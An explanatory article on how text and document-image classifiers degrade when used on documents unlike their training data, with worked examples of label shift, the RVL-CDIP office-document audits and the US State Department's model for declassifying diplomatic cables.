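# Using a text classifier on documents it was not trained for: how it fails and how to check it

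## What changes when a text classifier meets a new kind of document

A text classifier is a computer model that sorts documents into categories fixed in advance. A spam filter is a familiar example. Other classifiers identify a text's language or likely author, or determine whether a product review is favourable. The model learns from examples that people have already sorted, which come from a particular source, such as one company's email or one newspaper's archive. People often then run it on documents from a different source. It still returns an answer for every document, but the answers can be much worse without the output looking any different.

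### Building and testing a classifier

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses a short film review to show the arithmetic inside a simple classifier. Building a classifier starts with labelled examples, which are documents that people have assigned to the right category. A program then turns each document into numbers called features. The textbook's classifier uses six: the number of favourable words, the number of unfavourable words, whether the word "no" appears, the number of first- and second-person pronouns, whether there is an exclamation mark, and the logarithm of the review's length. Each feature has a weight. Each favourable word adds 2.5 to the total and each unfavourable word subtracts 5, so one unfavourable word cancels out two favourable ones. The weighted total for this review is 0.833. An S-shaped function called the sigmoid converts that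 total into a score of 0.70, which can be read as a 70% chance that the review is positive. Because the score is above the threshold of 0.5, the review is classified as positive.

Training finds the weights. For each labelled example, the program computes a score, measures how far it is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Newer systems differ mainly in where the numbers come from. They compute an embedding, a long list of values that a language model derives from the text, instead of having a person decide what to count. Embeddings tend to put documents of similar meaning close together. The score and the threshold work as before. Whoever runs the classifier has to choose the threshold, which need not be 0.5. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed documents.

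To test a classifier, developers hold back some labelled documents during training and compare its answers on them with the human labels. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is the obvious measure but often a bad one. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company looking for the 100 tweets about its pies among a million. A classifier that labelled every tweet "not about pie" would be 99.99% accurate but would miss all 100.

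Better measures separate the kinds of error. Recall is the share of truly positive documents that the classifier finds. The false-positive rate is the share of truly negative documents that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are truly positive. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure that is closer to the lower of the two. Prevalence, the share of all documents that are truly positive, does not depend on the classifier. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page for developers, defines AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive document scores above a randomly chosen negative one. AUC measures ranking and does not depend on the threshold.

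All of these figures describe the documents in the test. Developers usually make the test set by splitting one pile of labelled documents at random. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026) points out that both halves then have the same distribution, so the test cannot show any difference between the training source and the place where people will use the model. A good score is evidence only that the classifier does well on more documents of the kind it learned from.

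### Why people reuse a finished classifier

Retargeting means applying a classifier to a new source of documents without rebuilding it for that source. People do this mostly to avoid paying someone to read and label new examples, which is expensive when the categories need a doctor or a lawyer to judge them. They can instead use an existing model whose task has the same name.

A classifier can do worse on a new kind of document even when the labels stay the same. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) covers ten social-media datasets in five languages, all reduced to the same four labels (joy, sadness, anger and fear). The texts ranged from tweets to Reddit posts to online comments, and different teams had labelled them under different guidelines. The researchers took two encoders (fairly small language models), trained them further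 on one dataset and tested them on the others. They also tested systems that had seen no labelled examples and worked from a written question. The three best of these systems came within about one point, on a 100-point F1 scale, of an encoder trained on the dataset being tested, and they beat encoders trained on a different dataset by 8 to 15 points. The two comparisons suggest that reusing an encoder on a different dataset lowered F1 by roughly nine to sixteen points on average, though the results varied a lot between datasets.

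A large language model may well be the better default for someone with no suitable labels. With labels from the right source, a small classifier can be the better choice. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that small trained encoders matched or beat prompted large models on its benchmarks, at a tenth to a hundredth of the running cost. Because of that difference, people with millions of documents to sort still use small classifiers, and are still tempted to reuse them on new kinds of documents.

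### Three kinds of shift

Some notation helps in saying what can differ between two sources. Write x for a document and y for its true category, and let p(x, y) be the probability of drawing that document with that category from a given source. There are two equivalent ways to split it:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Here p(x) describes which documents turn up, and p(y) describes how common each category is. p(y|x) is the probability of a category given the text, and p(x|y) describes what documents in a category look like. Distribution shift is any difference in p(x, y) between the training source and the new source. Researchers distinguish three main kinds, according to which factor changes. Suppose an electricity company has trained a classifier to pick out complaints from customers' letters.

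Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose the customers switch from letters to chat messages. "Still no power, day 3" is a complaint in either format, so the right answer for a given text has not changed. The classifier can still fail because it was trained on letters. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, explain that training does little to constrain a model's behaviour in regions where it had few examples, and a change in p(x) can move most of the new documents into such a region. Their example is Twitter's decision in 2017 to double the maximum length of a tweet. The shift can also happen gradually. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tracked the average position of web documents in embedding space from year to year and found that the movement within a single corpus was about as large as the distance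 between two different corpora.

Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, the company fixes a billing fault, and complaints fall from one letter in five to one in a hundred, but the complaints that still arrive read just like the old ones. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) also changes. If the classifier correctly gave a letter a 50% chance of being a complaint when a fifth of all letters were complaints, the same letter now has a chance of about 4%, but the classifier still outputs 0.5.

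With concept shift, p(y|x) changes because the meaning of the category has changed. Suppose a regulator rules that any request for a refund counts as a complaint. A polite refund letter that was labelled negative before the ruling would now be labelled positive. The letters themselves may not have changed, so studying them would not reveal the shift. González and colleagues call this the hardest kind of shift for any learned model because the model has no access to what changed; somebody has to supply new labelled examples.

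These terms are not fully settled. Label shift, for example, is also called "prior probability shift", "target shift" and several other names. In practice, moving from one source of documents to another usually involves more than one kind of shift. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* describes medical and legal documents in which practices, writing conventions and disease rates all change at once, with different changes dominant in different periods.

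### Ten thousand new documents

Label shift is the easiest kind to put numbers on. Take a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. With r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and π for prevalence, the share of documents it flags is rπ + f(1 − π), and precision is the correct part of that:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose 20% of the test documents were positive, and someone then runs the classifier on 10,000 documents from a new source where only 1% are positive. Recall and the false-positive rate are the same in both columns below.

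| In 10,000 documents | Test source, 20% positive | New source, 1% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 2,000 | 100 |
| Truly negative | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| Rightly flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 400 | 495 |
| All flagged | 2,200 | 585 |
| Missed | 200 | 10 |
| Precision | 82% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% |

The classifier flags 585 documents, of which 90 are right, and misses 10. It still flags the same proportion of positives and of negatives as before, but precision has dropped from about 82% to about 15% because negatives now make up a much larger share of the documents. Accuracy has gone up slightly. AUC has not changed because it compares positives with negatives in pairs, regardless of how many there are of each. Getting back to 82% precision with the same recall would require the false-positive rate to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

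Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, observed this in real data, though in share-index futures prices rather than text. Their detector scanned the prices for jumps caused by official economic announcements, and because the announcement dates are public, they could check every detection. Precision averaged 0.955 on two sets of candidate dates where most or all were genuine, but it was only 0.183 on a third set with a prevalence of about 10%. The formula above, given the right prevalence, predicted 0.177.

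The worked example is optimistic because it assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same on the new documents. This is the usual textbook position, and *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) states that prevalence affects precision but not the other two measures. That holds under pure label shift. But *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) models medical predictors in populations with different mixes of causes, and at least one of the two rates changed in every scenario. If the false-positive rate on the new documents were 10% instead of 5%, the classifier would flag 1,080 of the 10,000, and only about one in twelve of those flags would be correct.

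### Why nobody notices

A text classifier does not report an error when it meets a document unlike anything in its training, because it can only return one of its categories. *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on this problem, gives the example of news topics. A topic classifier trained before the COVID-19 outbreak of December 2019 has no category for articles about the disease, so it assigns them to one of its existing topics.

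The confidence score also gives little warning, because it comes from the same weights as the answer, and those weights come from the training source. If the textbook film review is pasted ten times into a single document, the opinion is the same, and a human reader would be puzzled but not misled. But the word counts are ten times larger, so the penalty for unfavourable words outweighs everything else. The score drops from 0.70 to about 0.001, which changes the rating from fairly likely to be positive to almost certainly negative. Developers can calibrate scores so that about 70% of the documents scored 0.7 really are positive. But calibration is always relative to some sample, as González and colleagues note, and a classifier generally cannot be well calibrated for both its training documents and a new set with a different prevalence.

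The old test result remains accurate for the old documents, and anyone who asks how good the classifier is will be given that number. It may be even less informative than it appears. Huang and colleagues point out that if nearly all the documents in a test are positive, precision is high whatever the false-positive rate, so the test barely measures the false-positive rate, which will matter most when positives become rare.

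Correct labels for the new documents would expose the problem, but nobody has them, and if they existed there would be little need for the classifier. The error rate cannot be determined from the unlabelled documents alone. In the example above, the number of flagged documents falls from 2,200 to 585, which looks reasonable for a source with fewer positives. But an analyst who used the flagged share to estimate prevalence would report nearly 6% when the true figure is 1%.

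Whether anyone notices the failure depends on how the output is used. If a person reads the 585 flagged documents, the 495 wrong ones will be hard to overlook. If another program deletes or counts the flagged documents, nobody sees those errors. Missed documents are harder to catch in either case, because the 10 missed positives are scattered among 9,415 unflagged documents, about one in every 940, and no one is likely to read that many.

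### A demonstration with genres

Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, measured what happens when only the subject matter changes. Their classifiers had to recognise the genre of a text: news report, opinion piece, instructions, personal diary, encyclopedia article or product review. Genre should not depend on topic, and people can tell instructions from a news report whether the subject is football or tax. A classifier, however, can score well in training by using a shortcut, a cue that happens to go with the label in that particular collection. If the question-and-answer pages in the training set are often about hurricanes, the classifier can learn to treat the word "hurricane" as evidence for that genre.

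To test for this, the researchers first built a topic model, a program that scores any document on each of 25 subjects. For each subject, they trained one classifier on the documents that scored highest and another on those that scored lowest. When the subject was sport, for example, the second classifier had seen almost nothing about sport. They then tested both classifiers on new documents about the subject. The training sets were the same size and every genre had the same number of documents throughout, so genre prevalence could not explain a difference between the classifiers' results.

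F1 fell by an average of 20 to 30 points across topics when the training set had no documents on the test topic. The drop was largest for small training sets, but it persisted with a thousand documents per genre. Human raters scored 93% on a sample of the same short extracts, so the text contained the information needed to classify them. Adding artificial training documents on the missing topic recovered 2 to 6 points on average.

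Each genre came from a single source (all the reviews from Amazon, all the instructions from the StackExchange question sites), so the models may partly have learned to recognise websites. The researchers stripped out numbers and punctuation to limit this, which probably helped but can't have removed the problem. This weakness in the design doesn't explain the drop, because both training sets drew on the same websites, but it means we can be less sure that the models had learned genre in the first place.

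These results are from 2023, and the models were already not new. The researchers also gave ChatGPT five examples of each of two genres and asked it to sort further texts. It got 83% right when the examples matched the topic of the test and 42% when they did not, which is worse than chance, though on only 72 trials. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina, 2024) repeated the exercise with stronger models. GPT-4o's score fell from 90.4% to 68.8% when the topics did not match. Detailed instructions to attend to style and purpose and ignore the subject raised it to 76.0%. So large models can take the same shortcut as small classifiers, and a written instruction can partly block it if someone knows which shortcut to forbid.

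Usually nobody knows that in advance, and research on the general problem has not got very far. Costache and colleagues surveyed work on the case where new documents bring new categories, and found that most of it has been on images and comparatively little on text. One common approach sets aside any document that fits none of the known categories well enough. This requires another threshold, and there is no good way to choose it without knowing how many unfamiliar documents to expect. Such a detector may also react to a change in formality or tone and set aside documents that belong to a known category. Costache and colleagues found no single framework that could detect a new category, name it and adapt to it. They favour continual learning, in which the model keeps training as new documents arrive. Where the meaning of a category has changed, though, González and colleagues see no way for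 a model to adapt without outside information about the change, and providing it will probably mean labelling some of the new documents.

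## Office documents: from one industry's archive to everyone else's files

Many companies want a classifier to sort their office documents by type, such as letter, invoice, résumé or budget. Most research on the task uses pages from one source, the internal files of American tobacco companies, which became public through lawsuits. Almost none of those pages were created on a computer, and none were written after 2006. Three studies, all co-written by the computer scientist Stefan Larson, took classifiers trained on these pages and tested them on documents from other sources.

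### How the two collections came about

The tobacco companies released their papers during litigation and under the settlements that followed. About seven million of these documents went into a research collection called IIT-CDIP. *Evaluation of Deep Convolutional Nets for Document Image Classification and Retrieval* (Harley, Ufkes and Derpanis, 2015) introduced RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 page images from that collection in 16 categories. The standard split has 320,000 pages for training, 40,000 for tuning and 40,000 for testing. Tobacco-3482, a smaller sample from the same archive, has 3,482 pages in ten categories.

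Neither collection came with definitions of its categories. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, an audit of the larger collection, Larson and Leach (2026) report that the labels probably came from staff at the library that hosted the tobacco papers, but that nobody recorded who assigned them or by what rules. Harley and colleagues chose their 16 categories partly because each had at least 25,000 documents in the archive.

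Nearly all the pages in RVL-CDIP are scans of English documents from the tobacco industry, dating from roughly the 1950s to 2006. Larson and Leach found that 29 of 34 papers reporting results on RVL-CDIP had tested document classification only on data from the same archive. The best published accuracy, 98.8%, was therefore measured on tobacco industry documents.

### Classifiers that use only the text

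In *Exploring Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classifiers Trained on Tobacco-3482 and RVL-CDIP*, Larson, Singh and colleagues (2021) extracted the words from both collections' scanned pages with optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts a picture of text into text. They trained MobileBERT, a small language model, separately on each collection, then gathered about 750 documents from outside the tobacco industry, all from 2010 to 2021. The table gives the percentage each classifier got right. The archive figures for résumés cover the whole category, and a dash marks a category the researchers did not test.

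| Category | Tobacco-3482: archive | Tobacco-3482: new sources | RVL-CDIP: archive | RVL-CDIP: new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 93.2 | 89.3 | 70.8 | 90.7 |
| Letter | 89.5 | 89.5 | 82.0 | 83.8 |
| Résumé, short | 100 | 44.3 | 96.0 | 88.0 |
| Résumé, long (CV) | 100 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 100 |
| News | 89.5 | 30.0 | 76.8 | 73.3 |
| Scientific | 85.2 | 53.4 | – | – |
| Invoice | – | – | 81.2 | 69.2 |

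The drop in accuracy was very uneven, even within one category. The classifier trained on Tobacco-3482 recognised nearly all the long CVs but fewer than half of the short résumés. Deleting tell-tale words, such as "invoice" from the invoices, barely changed most scores, but it cut the number of invoices the RVL-CDIP classifier got right from 18 to 12 out of 26.

Some of these samples are tiny (there were only 30 news articles), and the text also differed in quality. The archive text came from OCR and contained misreadings, while the new text was extracted directly from Word and PDF files. The cleaner text may have hidden part of the loss in accuracy, and may partly explain why the RVL-CDIP classifier did better on new forms than on old ones. Another possible reason is that the new forms were all blank. OCR quality does affect accuracy. When Larson and Leach trained and tested the same models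 on the output of a better OCR program, accuracy on the archive test rose by 4.1 to 8.3 points.

In 2022, Larson, Lim and colleagues released a larger benchmark in two parts in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*. The first part, RVL-CDIP-N, was designed to test covariate shift, where the documents are new but the categories stay the same. Its 1,002 pages come from web searches and from DocumentCloud, a public repository with many government and legal records. The researchers found enough examples for only 12 of the 16 categories, and they kept only clear-cut examples.

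The 2026 audit ran text classifiers on these pages. BERT, a widely used language model, scored 92.3% on the archive test and 86.6% on the new pages. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, fell from 92.5% to 88.8%, and a simple classifier based on word counts fell from 88.9% to 84.6%. Losses of about four to six points are unwelcome, but the classifiers would still be usable for many purposes.

### Classifiers that use the page image

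Other classifiers work from an image of the page rather than its text, so they can use layout, typeface and scanner marks as evidence. In the 2022 tests by Larson and colleagues, five such models scored between 87% and 93% on the archive test and between 57% and 79% on RVL-CDIP-N. The seven image models trained for the audit scored similarly, with 89% to 93% on the archive and 61% to 71% on the new pages.

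Models that use the text as well as the page image can still do badly on unfamiliar documents. LayoutLMv2, which uses the image, the words and their positions, did worst of all in 2022, falling from 88.7% to 55.6%. In the audit, which used better OCR, the related model LayoutLM lost only 2.4 points, while its successor LayoutLMv3, which adds the page image, lost 11.1.

The clean look of modern files was one possible cause of the models' errors. To test this, Larson and colleagues added artificial scanner noise to the new pages. Most scores hardly changed, and the best model's fell from 78.6% to 70.6%.

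The models may also have relied on a shortcut, the identification codes stamped on pages during the litigation to keep track of them. These codes are on 92% of RVL-CDIP pages, and neighbouring numbers tend to belong to documents of the same type. On handwritten pages, 99.9% of the codes begin with the digit 5. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on the codes alone, and it got 69% right, compared with about 6% for guessing. Erasing the codes from the test pages lowered the accuracy of the image models by 3.1 to 4.8 points and that of the two BERT-type text models by less than two.

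The codes raise scores on the archive test, but they do not explain the failure on new sources. Image models trained on pages without codes did no better on RVL-CDIP-N than before, and several did slightly worse. The models had presumably learned other features of the old scans that were just as unhelpful on other documents.

The new pages are not inherently hard to classify. SigLIP 2, a general model that matches images to captions and had no training on RVL-CDIP, got 93.1% of them right from the category names alone, but only 54.0% on the archive test. Clear-cut examples suit a model that has only category names to work from. They should also have been easy for the trained classifiers, which would probably lose more accuracy on a random sample of a company's files than they did on these pages.

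### Pages that fit no category

A classifier in an office will also receive documents that fit none of its categories, and it should set them aside for a person. The second part of the 2022 benchmark, RVL-CDIP-O, tests this with court filings, sheet music, timelines, schedules and other pages outside all 16 categories. It had 3,415 pages on release, and the audit used 2,915.

The difficulty lies in how the classifier computes its confidence. For each category i it gives the page a raw score z<sub>i</sub>, and a function called softmax turns the 16 raw scores into shares:

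share of category i = e^(z<sub>i</sub>) / (e^(z<sub>1</sub>) + … + e^(z<sub>16</sub>))

The shares always add up to 1, and there is no share for "none of these". Suppose a page of sheet music looks little like an email and even less like the other 15 categories, so it gets a raw score of −5 for email and −10 for each of the others. Email's share is e^(−5) / (e^(−5) + 15e^(−10)), or about 0.91. Raw scores of 5 and 0 would give the same result, because the shares depend only on the differences between scores. A page that resembles nothing in the training set can therefore get the same confidence as a perfect example. Larson and colleagues show a page that belongs to none of the categories, which an image model called DiT labelled "email" with a confidence of 0.912.

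This is the usual behaviour. In the audit, BERT's average top share was 0.99 on familiar types from new sources and 0.93 on pages with no right answer. Both studies also tried the energy score, the logarithm of the sum in the formula's denominator, which, unlike the top share, depends on the overall level of the raw scores. In the sheet-music example it would be about −4.9, against 5.1 for raw scores of 5 and 0. On real pages it helped some models and hurt others.

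A confidence threshold can still work if confidence is usually lower on pages that fit none of the classifier's categories. AUC measures this separation, with 0.5 meaning none. When Larson and Leach compared the archive's own test pages with RVL-CDIP-O, five image models scored 0.84 to 0.93. When the pages from known categories also came from new sources, the same models scored 0.59 to 0.67, because they had mostly been separating old scans from modern pages. BERT and RoBERTa scored about 0.84 to 0.87 in both comparisons.

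Even that is too weak to rely on. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of pages of familiar types from new sources, the best of 13 trained models also accepted 59.5% of the pages that fitted no category.

### Errors and duplicates in the original test

All these comparisons start from a score on the archive test, and that score is unreliable. In *On Evaluation of Document Classification with RVL-CDIP* (2023), Larson, Lim and Leach estimated from a sample that 8.1% of the labels were wrong. For the audit, seven student volunteers checked all 400,000 pages over about two years and found that 10.5% were mislabeled. About half of the mislabeled pages belonged to no category, most of the rest belonged to a different one, and a few fitted several equally well.

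Many of the errors come from categories that nobody had defined. Scanned cheques appear under both budget and invoice, and press releases under both news article and presentation. The letter category is the worst, with 31% of its labels wrong, often because the page is a memo. Only 1.5% of résumé labels are wrong. The auditors had to write their own definitions before they could count errors, so another team would get somewhat different numbers.

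Tobacco-3482 also has labeling problems. In *Label Errors in the Tobacco3482 Dataset*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) found that 11.7% of the dataset's pages had a wrong label or fitted no category, and that another 16.7% had more than one valid label. They reviewed one image model's 554 mistakes and stopped counting 196 of them as errors, which raised its accuracy from 84% to nearly 90%.

Label errors can thus lower a good classifier's score, but they can also raise it if the classifier has learned to repeat them. On 1,166 RVL-CDIP test pages that the auditors moved to another category, LayoutLMv3 gave the old, wrong label 76% of the time and the right one 16% of the time. A model that scores 98.8% on this test must be reproducing most of the test's label errors.

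Duplicates only raise the score. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of RVL-CDIP's test pages have a copy or near-copy in the training set, either a second scan of the same page or the same printed form with different entries. The share is 82% for specifications and 4% for handwritten pages. Leaving out all the duplicated test pages lowered the trained models' accuracy by 1.8 to 4.2 points. Image models not trained on RVL-CDIP scored about the same with or without those pages, so the remaining pages were not simply harder.

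Once the labels were corrected and the codes and duplicates removed, models that the auditors retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than on the original test. The label errors had lowered scores more than the duplicates and codes had raised them. Without retraining, a classifier can do much worse on the cleaned test. Donut, a published model, fell from 95.2% to 86.0%.

The label errors also distort the comparison with new sources. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the same models trained on the original and the corrected labels. On the archive, the models trained on corrected labels are also tested against corrected labels.

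| Classifier | Input | Original labels: archive | Original labels: new sources | Corrected labels: archive | Corrected labels: new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Text | 92.3 | 86.6 | 95.7 | 91.7 |
| RoBERTa | Text | 92.5 | 88.8 | 96.0 | 92.5 |
| AlexNet | Image | 89.3 | 61.4 | 92.8 | 73.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Image | 90.9 | 66.6 | 94.3 | 78.1 |
| DiT | Image | 92.8 | 71.2 | 95.9 | 86.9 |
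| LayoutLMv3 | Text and image | 94.8 | 83.7 | 97.5 | 97.2 |

Training on the corrected labels almost closes the gap for LayoutLMv3. Nearly all of its gain is on handwritten pages, which make up 18% of RVL-CDIP-N. Versions trained on the original labels classified between 16% and 31% of these pages correctly, while versions trained on the corrected labels classified 93% correctly. Bad training labels therefore caused most of this model's apparent trouble with modern documents. The image-only models improved too but still lost 9 to 20 points on new sources. Some of the improvement may only reflect shared category definitions, because the same research group corrected the archive's labels and labelled the new pages.

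### Whether more training data helped

In the 2021 study, the classifier trained on RVL-CDIP did much better on short résumés and news articles than the one trained on Tobacco-3482, which had about a hundredth as many training pages. Larson and colleagues thought the extra data was the likely reason. It may well be, but the two collections also differ in their categories and in how their makers sampled the archive, and nobody varied the amount of data while keeping these the same.

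All seven image models in the audit lost more than 20 points on documents from new sources, so 320,000 training pages were clearly not enough. Larson and Leach corrected the training set's labels and had to drop about 23,000 pages that had no single right category. Image models trained on the smaller, corrected set gained 10 to 16 points on the new documents.

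## Declassification: from diplomatic cables to later years, files and emails

The US State Department built a classifier for old diplomatic cables, the written reports and instructions sent between Washington and its embassies. It trained the classifier on cables its own reviewers had read, using their decisions about which ones the public could see. These labels were better than the tobacco archive's, because nobody recorded who labelled that archive or by what rules. The department then used the classifier on cables from later years and began adapting it to other records. It has published its checks on one later year, and in one of those checks the problem apparently lay with the reviewers.

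### Three piles of cables

Under an executive order, classified American records become public automatically after 25 years unless an agency reviews and exempts them. State Department staff used to review cables by hand, and took a full year to get through about 100,000. Eric Stein, then in charge of the department's records, described the work at a public meeting of the committee that advises on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law under which people request government records (Office of Government Information Services, *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2023). He said that reviewers typically declassify 98 to 99% of what they read, and that he had wondered why the task needed so many people.

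Five data scientists built the classifier between October 2022 and January 2023. They trained it on decisions reviewers made in 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996. They then compared its predictions with decisions reviewers made in 2022 about cables from 1997. This is a stricter test than randomly splitting one set of cables, because the test cables and the decisions about them both came from later years than the training data.

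The model scores each cable from 0, for those most like the cables that reviewers declassified, to 1, for those most like the cables they exempted. The department uses two thresholds. In the example that officials showed the committee, a cable scoring below 0.10 goes into the "declassify" pile, a cable above 0.90 goes into the "keep classified" pile, and a person reads everything in between. The slides, the State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023), give 0.01 as the lower threshold for the real runs. The stricter setting makes sense because only 3.47% of the 1997 cables were exempt. A score of 0.10, if it were calibrated, would mean that a cable was about three times as likely as average to need protection.

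### The test on 1997 cables

The table compares the model's answers with the reviewers' decisions. The rounded numbers follow from the department's figure of 3.47%.

| Model's answer | Cables | Reviewers declassified | Reviewers exempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 48,707 | 48,361 | 346 |
| Undecided, sent to a person | 28,433 | about 26,790 | about 1,640 |
| Keep classified | 883 | 164 | 719 |
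| All | 78,023 | about 75,320 | about 2,710 |

The model was right on 99.29% of the cables it marked "declassify" and on 81.43% of those it marked "keep classified". Jeffery Charlston, who ran the review programme, wrote in an article for the American Historical Association (2023) that the model was overprotective by design, since people check every cable it would withhold. He may be right, but the lower figure also shows that scores at the top of the range were too high. If they had been calibrated, at least 90% of the cables scoring above 0.90 would have been exempt from declassification.

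Press coverage mostly gave a single number. Government Executive's *State Dept. looks to AI for declassification, FOIA processing* quoted the department's chief data scientist on "around 96% agreement" with human reviewers, and Federal News Network reported Stein's figure of 97%. Neither figure is very informative, because so few cables need to stay classified. Declassifying all 78,023 cables without reading them would have been correct 96.53% of the time. If 98 to 99% of cables can be declassified, as Stein said, declassifying everything would be more accurate than either reported figure.

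The department's slide showed the 96.53% next to the model's accuracy of 98.97%. But the model's figure covers only the 49,590 cables on which it gave a firm answer, and those were the easier ones. On the same cables the clerk would have scored 97.85%, with 1,065 errors to the model's 510. The model therefore roughly halved the errors, which is a real gain but a smaller one than a reader would infer from the slide.

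The case for the model is stronger if we look at what happens to the roughly 2,710 exempt cables. Under the three-way split, people would read the undecided cables and those marked "keep classified", which together come to 29,316, or about 38% of the total. They would miss the 346 exempt cables in the "declassify" pile. If they read a random 38% instead, they would miss about 1,690. So the model was good at choosing which cables people should read, although it still put roughly one exempt cable in eight in the wrong pile.

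These figures may slightly overstate the model's performance. Stein recalled that early comparisons with the 1997 decisions showed only 50 or 60% accuracy and that the team kept working, partly by fixing faults in how the data was structured. The team also seems to have chosen its thresholds after seeing the test results. When developers repeatedly consult a test set, they gradually end up fitting the model to it.

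The labels had errors too. Stein acknowledged that the team had assumed the original human decisions were perfect, knowing they weren't. David Kirby, who managed the department's electronic archive, said that when staff took the 1997 conflicts back to reviewers, the reviewers in many cases sided with the model against the earlier decision. Some of the 346 apparent leaks were therefore probably not leaks. But staff took back only the conflicts, so they did not recheck cases where the model had learned a reviewer's mistake and repeated it.

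### The 1998 cables

In 2023 the department ran the model on 121,536 cables from 1998. It marked 72,891 "declassify" and 1,427 "keep classified", and left 47,218 undecided. It therefore decided 61% of the cables, compared with 64% for 1997. The similar percentages are not evidence that the decisions were right. The department did not yet have human decisions to compare them with, and its slide shows question marks in place of the accuracy figures for 1998.

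Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, a poster by the department's data scientists, describe what came next. Reviewers checked 3,014 cables: all of those marked "keep classified" and a random sample of those marked "declassify". The data scientists used the results to retrain the model and ran it again on the whole year. This time it marked 91% of the cables "declassify" and 1% "keep classified", and the undecided share fell from 39% to 8%. Reviewers then checked a new sample. (Charlston's account differs slightly, with a hand-read sample and a retraining before the 61% run.)

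| When reviewers checked | Model's answer | Cables checked | Expected agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | Declassify | 1,587 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Before retraining | Keep classified | 1,427 | 81.4% | 86.9% |
| After retraining | Declassify | 2,037 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| After retraining | Keep classified | 405 | 85.0% | 58.1% |

The check before retraining is good evidence that the model worked on cables one year newer than any it was trained on, because agreement in both piles was slightly above the 1997 level.

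The jump to 91% is harder to interpret. A smaller undecided pile saves labour, but a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate. The cables that reviewers had checked also came from the two piles where the model was already confident, so they were not the most useful for learning about hard cases. The support for the larger "declassify" pile is the 99.5% agreement in the later check, or about ten disagreements in 2,037 cables.

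The department accepted the model's answer on 80% of the 1998 cables, about 97,000, and people decided the rest, including every exemption. If reviewers would have objected to 0.5% of the 97,000, the department declassified around 490 cables that a reviewer would have withheld. That estimate is based on only about ten disagreements, so the true number could easily be half that or nearly double.

### When the reviewers' standard moves

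At 58.1% agreement, reviewers rejected about 170 of the 405 "keep classified" answers, when the data scientists had expected about 61. That gap is too large to be due to sampling chance. Stehle and colleagues concluded that the reviewers had misread the declassification guidance, not that retraining had damaged the model. They reported that the problem went away after the department went over the policy with the reviewers.

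The misreading made reviewers too willing to release cables, because a reviewer who disagrees with "keep classified" wants to declassify. If the data scientists had treated those judgements as correct and retrained the model on them, it would have learned the misreading and applied it to every later cable.

The same mistake would have been almost impossible to notice in the other pile, because a reviewer who is too willing to release will nearly always agree with "declassify". If the same people checked both piles with the same misunderstanding, the 99.5% partly reflects their leniency, and the estimate of 490 wrongly released cables is too low.

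The department's explanation is plausible, but the public evidence for it is two sentences on a poster. Stehle and colleagues do not say which guidance was misread or by how many reviewers, and they give no agreement figure from after the correction. A weaker retrained model could also have contributed to the drop.

The usual remedy when a classifier moves to new documents is to collect fresh expert labels, but here the fresh labels were the problem. p(y|x) had changed because reviewers were labelling the same kind of text differently. A deliberate change of policy would look identical in the data, but the model should follow a policy change and ignore a misreading of the guidance. Only someone who goes back to the written guidance can tell which has happened. The data scientists had reason to do so because they had written down, before the check, how much agreement they expected.

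The standard for release itself also changes. New topics appear depending on the year when diplomats wrote the cables, and new sensitivities depending on the year when reviewers judged them. Charlston pointed out that the 1998 cables differed from the training data in both respects. Stein explained that the model is retrained continually because events can make a subject sensitive overnight, even if it was harmless to release last year. Moving forward one year at a time keeps both changes small, which probably helped the programme a good deal. A model trained on decisions from 2020 and not retrained for ten years would lack this advantage.

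These changes are hard to separate in the final results for 1998. The department exempted 2% of the cables, down from 3.47% in the 1997 set. Diplomats may have written fewer sensitive cables, or reviewers may have become more lenient. The method itself also causes some of the fall, because reviewers can't exempt cables they don't read. At the disagreement rate in the later check, unread cables would account for about 0.4 of the 1.5 percentage points.

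### Files and emails

Cables were the easy place to start because, as Kirby told the committee, they all share the same format, with standard headers, tags and captions, although the 1997 and 1998 data still needed some cleaning. Even on cables, the model was poor at recognising information that belonged to another agency, which that agency has to review. Stein put this down to having far fewer examples.

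Email lacks this regularity, and there is much more of it. The department's chief data scientist said the number of classified emails doubled every two years and reached 12 million for 2018. Stein expected the cable model to "start to break down" on an email with two or three kinds of attachment, because the team had developed it specifically for cables. Each new type of record would need its own training. Kirby said memos and other files were already causing difficulties. At an event in October 2023, Stein said the technology also started to struggle a little with PDFs, photographs and videos, Federal News Network reported.

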